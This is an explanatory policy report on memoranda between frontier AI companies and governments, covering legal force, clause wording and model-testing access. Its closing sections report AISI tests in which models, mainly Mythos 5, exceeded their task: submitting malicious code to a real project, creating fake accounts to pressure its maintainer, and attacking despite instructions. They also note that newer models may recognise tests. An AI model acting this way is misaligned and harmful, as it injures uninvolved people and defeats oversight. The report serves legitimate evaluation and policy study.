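# What agreements between frontier AI companies and smaller states commit each side to

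## What a memorandum is and how to read its commitments

Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have signed memoranda of understanding with a range of governments. A memorandum is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, usually in wording that neither can enforce in court. These companies are called frontier AI companies because they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The memoranda cover access to those models for testing; the sharing of information about their capabilities and risks; compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models; and the use of AI in schools, health care and government offices.

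The memoranda are short and general. Ministers and companies tend to announce them as partnerships, and someone who reads only the announcement can easily mistake an intention to look into something for a promise to do it. Each side's commitments depend partly on the memorandum's legal status, which is usually weak, and partly on the wording of individual clauses, which varies a good deal.

### Who signs

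A ministry usually signs for the government. In the United Kingdom, it is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Tim Ayres, Australia's industry and science minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed Anthropic's memorandum with the Australian Government (2026).

The ministry often has the support of a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), the American one began as the AI Safety Institute, and Australia was still setting up its own in May 2026. Institutes also work with each other. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing expertise on emerging risks and good testing practice among the aims of a memorandum with the United Kingdom. To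 do most of their work, institutes need access to models that belong to the companies. The British government set up its institute without legal power to demand that access, so the institute tests models by agreement.

Most of the governments in question belong to smaller states, meaning states that neither host the headquarters of several leading AI developers nor can block a model's release worldwide. That definition includes some large economies, such as the United Kingdom, which ranks highest in the group because it has the most to bargain with. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that the company has worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023. The United Kingdom still fits the definition because this is only one headquarters, and the company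 has an American parent. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is with Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. Rwanda and Malta, which have no testing body of comparable standing, rank near the bottom. This ranking is a judgement about bargaining position, which nobody has measured.

### What makes a memorandum binding

Calling a document a memorandum of understanding does not determine whether it is legally binding. The University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, a guidance note for its staff, says the phrase has no specific meaning in English law. Whatever its title, a document creates a contract if there is an offer, an acceptance and an intention to create legal relations (English law also normally requires each side to give something in return). In Cambridge's own template, the first three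 clauses, which describe the collaboration, are not binding, but the rest are.

Intention is the element most often in dispute, and courts judge it by what the parties communicated "by words or conduct", not by what either privately thought. The leading modern statement of this test is *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2010. RTS was supplying automated production lines to the dairy company Müller for £1,682,000. Work began under a letter of intent, which later expired. The draft of the full contract provided that it would take effect only once both companies had signed and exchanged copies, but they never signed it. The court still found a binding contract, because the companies had agreed essentially all the terms, RTS had done substantial work, Müller had paid instalments of the agreed price, and in August 2005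 the two had met and changed the delivery plan as if a contract were already in place. The judges added that courts do not lightly find that parties have dropped a signing condition of this kind.

The published AI memoranda are very different from the facts of the RTS case. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) both end with the statement that they are "voluntary, not legally binding". The Australian Government's text "is not intended to have legal effect". The Google DeepMind memorandum has the fullest disclaimer, which also rules out any financial commitment and any duty to pursue a commercial agreement. Given this wording, and because the memoranda contain no price or specification, a court would very probably accept that the parties did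 not intend to be legally bound. The RTS case is relevant to later dealings, where a company and a ministry might agree definite terms and act on them. A judge might then find a contract on those later terms, but this would not turn the memorandum itself into a contract.

International law does not fill the gap, because a state and a company cannot make a treaty with each other. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952), the International Court of Justice rejected the British government's argument that an oil concession Iran had signed with a British company in 1933, after mediation at the League of Nations, was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. The court held that the concession was "nothing more than a concessionary contract", that the United Kingdom was not a party to it, and that the League's part in the negotiations did not change this. By the same reasoning,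 Australia's memorandum with Anthropic creates no obligation between Australia and the United States, and Google DeepMind's memorandum with the United Kingdom does not become part of a deal between states by stating the company's support for the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal.

Unlike memoranda with companies, memoranda between two governments can turn out to be treaties. The UN's International Law Commission is now drafting conclusions on how to tell. According to the drafting committee chair's statement, *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), a clause declaring a text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended, though other provisions may contradict it, and the label "memorandum" does not settle whether the text is binding. The committee left agreements with private entities outside its work, so its conclusions would apply to the memorandum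 between the Australian and British governments but not to either government's memoranda with companies.

Government lawyers have nevertheless developed a vocabulary for non-binding texts between states, and much of it carries over to the company memoranda. The Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), in *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, tells officials to write "will" where a treaty would have "shall". *’Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions* (Hill 2024), a set of slides by a treaty lawyer who advises the British Foreign Office, gives the same advice and recommends framing a text's purpose with phrases such as "seek to" and "intend to". Both also list "commitments" as the non-binding replacement for "obligations". So drafters choose "will", the strongest verb in most of the memoranda, because it signals a firm intention but no legal duty.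 A minister who speaks of a company's "commitments" under a memorandum is using the word accurately, though it means less than most listeners would suppose.

### Why not a contract, a treaty or a law

A state and an AI company cannot make a treaty, for the reason the International Court gave. Governments do sign contracts with AI companies, but a contract needs a specification and usually a price, and public bodies generally have to hold a competition before awarding a large one. A memorandum lets a minister and a chief executive sign before either side knows what it wants to buy or sell. The University of Cambridge describes its memoranda as mainly "a symbolic and diplomatic tool" and tells staff to use a contract wherever money or intellectual property is at stake.

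Legislation would bind every company, including those unwilling to sign an agreement, but it takes parliamentary time, and a company may choose not to offer its product in a small market. Britain has not yet decided whether to legislate. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has asked the government whether the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies remain sufficient or whether it is considering statutory requirements.

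A memorandum is quicker to conclude than a treaty but receives less scrutiny. According to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, a British government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeated votes. The government has no duty even to notify Parliament of non-binding arrangements with other states. A memorandum with a company is not a treaty, so the 21-day rule does not apply to it either.

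One reason companies sign is legitimacy, the public acceptance they gain when a government is seen to work with them. In *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) hope that Google DeepMind's British partnership will offer "a blueprint for other countries". Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* gives a more suspicious reading, that officials who come to depend on a company's tools may favour it when they make policy. That is conjecture, and the same article counters that the memorandum leaves the British government free to buy from Anthropic instead.

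### Four levels of access to a model

Vague wording conceals more about testing than about the other three subjects. "Access" can refer to at least four arrangements, which let a government find out very different things.

The weakest form of access is a briefing, often called a technical exchange, in which company and government specialists meet and share documents. The officials learn what the company decides to tell them and may never use a model themselves. Officials can run their own experiments through the public interface, meaning the chat window or the paid connection for software developers, but only once the model is on sale, when anyone else can do the same.

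Pre-release access lets testers use a finished model before the public can. Their findings can still affect the safeguards or the release date if the company allows enough time. A few days is enough for a quick check of known risks, but not much more.

The deepest of the four is access with safeguards removed. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that screen what users type and what the model produces. If a tester asks an ordinary model for help with a cyberattack and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards held on that attempt, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. To measure that, the tester needs the company to supply a version without the refusals and filters, which it would never sell. An institute needs to test both the safeguards and the underlying capability.

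When an institute gets access to a model is a separate question from how much access it gets. It might receive the ordinary model before release and the version without safeguards afterwards, or never. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes the official announcement that the American institute would have access "prior to and following" public release, which specifies the timing but not the level of access. The UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access", which specifies neither. It also promises British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which is unrelated to safety testing.

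### Five questions to put to a clause

Five questions bring out most of what a clause commits anyone to.

1. **Who acts?** Outsiders can hold a named party to a sentence. They cannot do much with "the partnership" or "this collaboration".
2. **Which verb?** "Will" is the strongest in common use, followed by "intends to" and "will seek to". "May include" commits nobody to anything, and a party can "explore" an idea by holding a meeting about it. The verb's object matters as much as the verb. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), a text with a Canadian developer, both sides "commit to exploring opportunities", which is a firm verb attached to almost nothing.
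3. **Can anyone measure the thing promised?** A number of megawatts or a named product would count. "Deeper cooperation" would not.
4. **Is there a date?** A deadline is best, but even an expiry date gives outsiders a point at which to ask what happened.
5. **What follows if nobody does it?** The answer might be a payment, a right to withdraw, a duty to report, or nothing.

The infrastructure section of the UK government's memorandum with OpenAI is a good test because data centres are expensive and readers care whether they are built. The section has three sentences. In the first, OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to deliver the priorities in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's AI strategy of January 2025. The sentence does well on the first two questions, since the actor is clear and the verb is "will". But OpenAI commits only to helping identify potential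 routes, so even a short list of options would fulfil the commitment. The sentence doesn't specify a site, a quantity of chips or power, or a sum of money.

The second sentence is even weaker. The work "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones", areas that the government designates for data centres and helps with planning permission and electricity. Exploring participation is only a possible part of the work, so OpenAI commits neither to doing that nor to participating. In the third sentence, "we", presumably both parties, "may also explore avenues" to develop research infrastructure. None of the three sentences has a date, and the memorandum has no expiry date, whereas the Google DeepMind one runs for 36 months. On the fifth question, the closing disclaimer rules out any legal consequence.

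A clause would pass all five tests if, for example, it required OpenAI to lease 50 megawatts of capacity in a named Growth Zone by the end of 2027, report progress to Parliament every six months, and pay a fixed sum if it missed the deadline. The memorandum contains no such clause.

At the time, Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* quoted Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, calling the agreement "very thin on detail", and Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* also found the details sparse. In March 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied, in Narayan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, that the memoranda existed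 to support industry cooperation, and referred the questioner to the published texts. The OpenAI text contains no specific, measurable deliverable on infrastructure.

Weakly worded clauses can still lead to projects. In the UK government's memorandum with Anthropic, the two sides were only "collaborating to explore" how AI might improve public access to government information. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and the company describes that project as building on the memorandum. Any enforceable duties would come from the project's own contract. The five questions therefore cover what a government is entitled to count on, which may be much less than it eventually gets.

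The fifth question also has answers outside the courts. Members of either House of Parliament can ask the government about progress. In February 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked about Google DeepMind's memorandum, and Lloyd (2026), in *DeepMind*, answered for the government that many commitments were still in their early phases. A disappointed ministry can also threaten to buy from another supplier or to legislate, though how effective those threats are depends on the size of the state.

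### Which texts are public

The method requires the actual wording, which this report lacks for several agreements. The British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Australian government has published its memorandum with Anthropic. *Government Departments* (Narayan, 2026) lists one more British memorandum, with the chip designer NVIDIA.

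Other agreements are known through descriptions. The main source for the American testing agreements of August 2024 is *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a press release from NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. Isaac and Larter summarise Google DeepMind's second British memorandum, on safety research with AISI, in a company blog post. The memorandum between the Australian and British governments is public as an official overview.

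When only the announcement of an agreement is public, it is largely impossible to tell how firmly each side is committed, because the announcement's wording may differ from the agreement's. "Will gain access" in a press release may correspond to "will provide", "intends to provide" or "may provide" in the agreement. Announcements also tend to leave out expiry dates, confidentiality terms and conditions on publishing test results.

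The published texts have gaps too. The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI mentions an "existing partnership" between the company and AISI, and its memorandum with Anthropic mentions a similar one, but neither sets out the terms. Any written details of the testing arrangements are in other documents. A published memorandum without a testing clause is therefore poor evidence that no testing takes place, and an announcement of "access" reveals little about how deep the access goes. There is not always a register to check for missing documents. DFAT's treaty lawyers clear Australia's non-binding instruments with foreign governments before signature but keep no collection of them.

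## The United States: testing agreements and one memorandum that binds

Two American agreements offer a useful comparison with those that smaller states have signed. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with a federal institute about testing new models. Government scientists have since had deep access to models, including unreleased ones and ones without safeguards, but no company has any known duty to provide it. OpenAI accepted firmer wording in an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general because it needed something from the state. That memorandum contains duties that a court can enforce, but none of them lets California test a model.

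### What the 2024 agreements provide

According to NIST's announcement, still the main public source on the two federal memoranda, each one "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to major new models before and after release. This wording is loose by the standard of the five questions. It does not state what the company must do, define a "major" model, or set a minimum number of days for testing. The framework could be anything from a detailed schedule to a general statement of intent.

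The agreements also cover joint research on evaluating capabilities and safety risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute, working with its British counterpart, "plans to provide feedback" to both companies on possible safety improvements. The announcement mentions no duty for a company to act on the feedback, hold back a model while tests continue, or let the institute publish its findings. Such terms may exist in the unpublished texts, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the agreements as voluntary.

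### Five companies and a narrower purpose

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. By late October 2026 the institute had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

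According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Another task is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre may therefore have to lobby against the AI rules of a smaller state that relies on the centre's results.

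On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under "updated MOUs".

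The two announcements are the best guide to what changed. The headline topic shifted from safety research, testing and evaluation in 2024 to national security testing in 2026. The later announcement adds the state of international AI competition to what the government wants to understand.

It is also more specific about the depth of access. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is the deepest of the four levels of access, but this doesn't show that the text of any agreement requires them to. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

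News coverage made the agreements sound firmer than the announcement did. In the announcement, the agreements "enable" government evaluation before release. Six days later, Rozen of Reuters wrote that the companies "would hand over" new models before the public got them. The story was about the Commerce Department removing its announcement of the three agreements from its website without saying why.

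### What the testing has produced

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, so the access is real and fairly regular. The figure does not show how many tests came before a release, how long testers had, or whether any result changed a launch.

The best evidence that the testing affected products dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of security improvements they had made after evaluations by the centre and the British institute. NIST (2025) calls the improvements "concrete", and the AI Security Institute says the joint work found vulnerabilities and helped the companies to fix them. The fixes were probably genuine, because a company gains little by falsely reporting security holes in its own products, although all four organisations want the partnership to look productive.

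Since then the centre has published less. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify the halt. By November the centre had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two unnamed former officials who said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

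The halt has not been total. The centre still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, about a week after the reported instruction. Khanna cites a July assessment, done with the British institute, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which it has tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale developed DualChem with the centre under a separate research agreement from February 2025, and that the government chose chemistry as the subject. None of this work appears to have depended on the testing agreements with the five developers, and very little of what those agreements have produced is public.

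Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, compares the technical reports that companies publish with new models. The reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the centre found. This is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work, since it may have shared its findings privately or under classification. The centre's smaller budget probably explains part of the difference. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer, which counts a government loan, puts it at about $15 million.

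### Federal power outside the agreements

The testing agreements had little to do with the federal decisions that affected releases in the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directed officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST, the centre's parent body, has only a consultative role in the design.

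The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. In August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that officials had settled the details of the cybersecurity tests but had not yet said which metrics they would use or how they would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

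Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. In a letter of 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend the export of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to prevent foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled access to the models. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails.

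The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that a contest among presidential advisers decided the matter and that the evaluations had little influence. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, and the centre again played only a minor role. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed the centre's findings.

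The federal government therefore has a great deal of evaluation leverage, meaning a state's ability to choose what to test and when, to publish the results, or to affect whether and how a company releases a model. Most of this leverage comes from powers such as export control, and the testing agreements add little. Those powers may also affect how companies behave under the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to the White House in late July to discuss the voluntary tests and his company's upcoming models. A chief executive has good reason to help a government that has just taken a competitor's models off the market. A smaller state could use the same wording as the American agreements and get less cooperation.

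### What California's attorney general could withhold

OpenAI's parent is a non-profit, and in 2025 it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. California law makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. That responsibility covers out-of-state non-profits that do business or hold assets in California, such as OpenAI's, which is incorporated in Delaware. Attorney General Rob Bonta could therefore have objected to the restructuring, and a lawsuit from his office might have delayed or stopped it.

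The California Attorney General (2025) has published the whole memorandum, which has 28 numbered clauses. Clause 22 contains the central exchange. The attorney general "shall not object" to the restructuring, and in return OpenAI made representations, or statements about how the new structure would work, on which the attorney general expressly relied. The non-profit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares. The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year.

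Under the memorandum, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The non-profit board's Safety and Security Committee keeps its authority to demand precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

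OpenAI also owes some things to the attorney general directly:

| Clause | What OpenAI must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval, and any material amendment to it | Promptly |
| 11 | Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | In advance |
| 18 | Meetings with senior company staff and with non-profit directors, and timely information about operations | Quarterly for staff, twice a year for directors |
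| 19 | Written notice before the non-profit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special shares, or a headquarters move out of California | At least 21 days before |
| 20 | Reimbursement for the reasonable cost of reviewing a clause 19 notice | After an invoice |

Clause 20 also requires a notice to include all material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period by sending a vague letter.

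### Why it binds, and how far

Almost everything in the California memorandum suggests that it is a contract. The signatories declare that they have authority to "bind their respective Party". Both sides accept the San Francisco Superior Court's jurisdiction over disputes. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Each side gives the other something of value. Unlike the British and Australian memoranda, this one has no disclaimer of legal effect.

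The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, but a court could presumably order OpenAI to comply. Attorney General Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having left out no material fact, and clause 28 reserves all of his rights. If OpenAI turned out to have withheld such a fact, Bonta could argue that the promise no longer held.

Some of the wording is as weak as any in the British texts. OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which almost any measure would satisfy. The headquarters will stay in California, subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law. The 21-day notice gives the attorney general time to react but no veto, so blocking a change of control would require powers from outside the memorandum. The memorandum also gives California less on testing than the federal centre gets from its voluntary agreements. A committee of OpenAI's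 non-profit can halt a release, but the attorney general has no right to examine a model or see test results.

The firmness and the gaps in these agreements follow from what each government had to bargain with. In 2024 the federal institute could offer expertise and legitimacy, which the companies wanted but didn't need. Bonta had something OpenAI could not easily do without, and he got the commitments in writing before giving it up. The subject matter may explain part of the contrast, because charity law is old and lawyers know how to draft a notice clause, while nobody has settled what adequate testing of a model involves. But it can't explain all of it, since a deadline for handing over a model is no harder to write than one for sending a letter.

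California obtained commitments only in the area where Attorney General Bonta had power, which was the governance of a charity he supervised. A smaller state that controls a data-centre site, an electricity connection or a large public contract could in principle ask for testing rights in exchange, but it would have to ask before granting the company what it wants.

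## The United Kingdom: three memoranda and a testing institute

The British government has less power over the companies than the US federal government or California does. It cannot order an American company to take a model offline worldwide, and OpenAI did not need its approval to restructure. Its testing institute, AISI, has found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic later fixed. The government has also published memoranda with three frontier companies, but these account for little of AISI's access to models.

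### What the three texts contain

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed with Google DeepMind in December.

| Subject | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and safety research | Both sides "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI | Work "may include expanding" the partnership with AISI | The company "will deepen its work" with AISI and give it "priority technical access" |
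| Information | Both intend to explore uses of Anthropic's data on how people use its models | Work may include a new programme for sharing technical information | "Enhanced" exchange on capabilities, economic effects and security risks |
| Infrastructure | Supply chains and future infrastructure, as a subject to explore | OpenAI will help to identify routes to the government's goals | No data-centre clause; both will support the launch of automated laboratories |
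| Public services | Both are exploring better online access to government information | Both will look for uses across government | Both will explore uses across the public sector; the company will seek to build a version of its Gemini model for England's curriculum |
| Term | None | None | 36 months |
| Disclaimer | Not binding; no effect on procurement | The same | The same, with no financial commitments and more detail on procurement |

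The testing language did not get steadily firmer. The UK government's memorandum with Anthropic uses the firm wording "will continue", but this commits the two sides only to carrying on existing work. The technical section of the UK government's memorandum with OpenAI opens with a general promise to collaborate on understanding and reducing risks. However, the sentence that mentions AISI begins "This may include", so OpenAI could decline everything it lists, including the information-sharing programme, joint safety research and new safeguards, and still keep to the memorandum.

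The UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind is the firmest of the three on testing, and the only one that promises AISI access to models. The promise is vague, but officials could at least cite it if the company refused access. The memorandum also specifies some of the information the company will exchange, including signs that AI progress is speeding up.

None of the three texts gives AISI a right to test a model before release, a minimum number of days with it, or a right to publish what it finds. They also have no clause on incident sharing, where a company promptly tells a government that its AI system has caused or nearly caused harm.

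The Google DeepMind text is more specific on public services than the others but not much firmer. It names a possible "Gemini for Government" package, which the company will only "explore". The commitment on science is stronger, as British researchers "will receive" priority access to four named tools. Three texts with three different companies are too few to show whether the ministry had become a better negotiator by December or whether Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was more willing to agree.

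### How ministers announced them

Kyle promised more from the OpenAI memorandum than it contains. OpenAI (2025) quotes him saying the partnership would create "high-paid tech jobs", drive investment in infrastructure and give Britain "agency" over how the technology develops. The memorandum contains no commitment on jobs or investment, and it gives Britain no say in OpenAI's decisions. In the same announcement, OpenAI more accurately summarised the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore".

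Kendall's department said in a press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, that Google DeepMind would open its first automated research laboratory in Britain in 2026 and use it mainly to look for new superconductors. In the memorandum itself, the two sides agree only to support the launch of such facilities, and they set no date.

According to the same press release, the department and Google DeepMind "will now work together to determine priority access" to the science tools, so they signed the clause before deciding what it meant in practice.

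### Testing came before the memoranda

AISI reported in February 2024, a year before the first of these memoranda, that it had begun testing models before their release. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published a pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. Google DeepMind dates its testing partnership with AISI to November 2023.

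Anthropic was already collaborating with AISI when it agreed in February 2025 to "continue" doing so. The work continued, and AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, covers a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The memoranda may help AISI, because a chief executive who has signed a public document may find it more awkward to cut off testers later. But there is no sign that any of the three gave AISI access it did not already have.

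AISI can test some models without an agreement because several developers, mostly Chinese, publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone with enough computing power run the models. In July 2026, AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI still needs the companies' consent to test closed models.

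### The separate research memorandum

On the day the government published its memorandum with Google DeepMind, AISI announced a second one with the company, on research. Both sides have described it but have not published its text alongside the main memorandum, and their descriptions differ slightly. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists "shared access to data and ideas", joint publications and dedicated work between the teams. Isaac and Larter, writing for the company, also list access to its "proprietary models". If the text includes access to models for research, that is a gain, because researchers often need to run many more experiments than a safety check requires.

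Both accounts include research on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is pursuing something its developers did not intend. Both also include research on AI's effect on the economy, which the company plans to study by having models attempt simulated work tasks that human experts then score. Google DeepMind adds a third subject, how a model might harm a user's wellbeing while following instructions correctly.

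Unlike a tester, who checks a company's product, a research partner publishes papers with the company and has some interest in staying on good terms with it. Research partnerships are common in science and may well produce better tests. Outsiders could judge this one more easily if they could read its terms for publishing research, especially on whether Google DeepMind can delay or veto a joint paper.

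### What AISI's access depends on

AISI has no legal power to demand models, so it has to give companies a reason to cooperate, and its staff are a large part of that reason. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, including, according to AISI, senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who have built these models know what to ask for, and their former colleagues are more likely to trust them with it.

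AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, according to an ABC News comparison with the American centre. It pays for tests that companies might not build themselves. For example, AISI spent five months preparing its hardest simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

AISI is also part of a government department, which gives it connections that a private testing firm would struggle to match. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design of that network. Officials with security clearance can compare a model's behaviour with classified information about what real attackers do. AISI doesn't publish how much of its testing draws on such material, so outsiders can only guess how much this advantage matters.

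In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for defeating the safeguards of even the best-defended AI systems. By July its staff were testing the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaving models. Companies have a practical reason to let such skilled testers in, since AISI may find weaknesses before criminals do.

The rest depends on the company's goodwill, which it can withdraw. An American export order could also stop a willing company from sharing a model with the British government. The order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5, but it did not shut AISI's testers out for long, if at all, since they were running the model by 25 July.

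An institute that depends on goodwill might also soften or withhold bad results. AISI's public record gives some reassurance. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But outsiders cannot tell how many results AISI has chosen not to publish.

### The Mythos 5 investigation

In July 2026 AISI was comparing how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. It had switched off the companies' filters against dangerous cyber activity, which AISI's *Incident Report* says it can do as a "trusted testing partner". It had also deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

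In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and published an account a week later. It was partly to blame, because it had not built live monitoring for the tests, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, as saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, defended the experiment as good science and approved of the disclosure, but agreed with Martin about monitoring. AISI has since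 tightened security and now requires its testers to justify internet access.

The October report examined why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, had access to the full chain of thought of every model they studied and ran all of them with the cyber filters off. They re-created the situation in a simulation with no internet connection, changed the information available to Mythos 5, and compared what it did next with its answers to direct questions about the target.

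The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would do real harm, but it still attacked in every sample. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

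The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and none of the others in more than 8%. Anthropic's newer models almost never did so. Those models also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had made them safer or they had become better at recognising tests.

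This uncertainty shows that even very deep access has limits. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 too heavily for completing tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this. Testers can see what a model can do by removing its filters and find clues about why it behaves as it does by reading its reasoning, but neither method shows what the developer rewarded during training. None of the three memoranda mentions training records.

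Anthropic cooperated closely. When the incident became public, the company said it pointed to a need for "a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic promised an in-depth analysis that would also cover three incidents it had disclosed itself. The two organisations then shared findings and agreed to let a small group on each side read the unredacted records.

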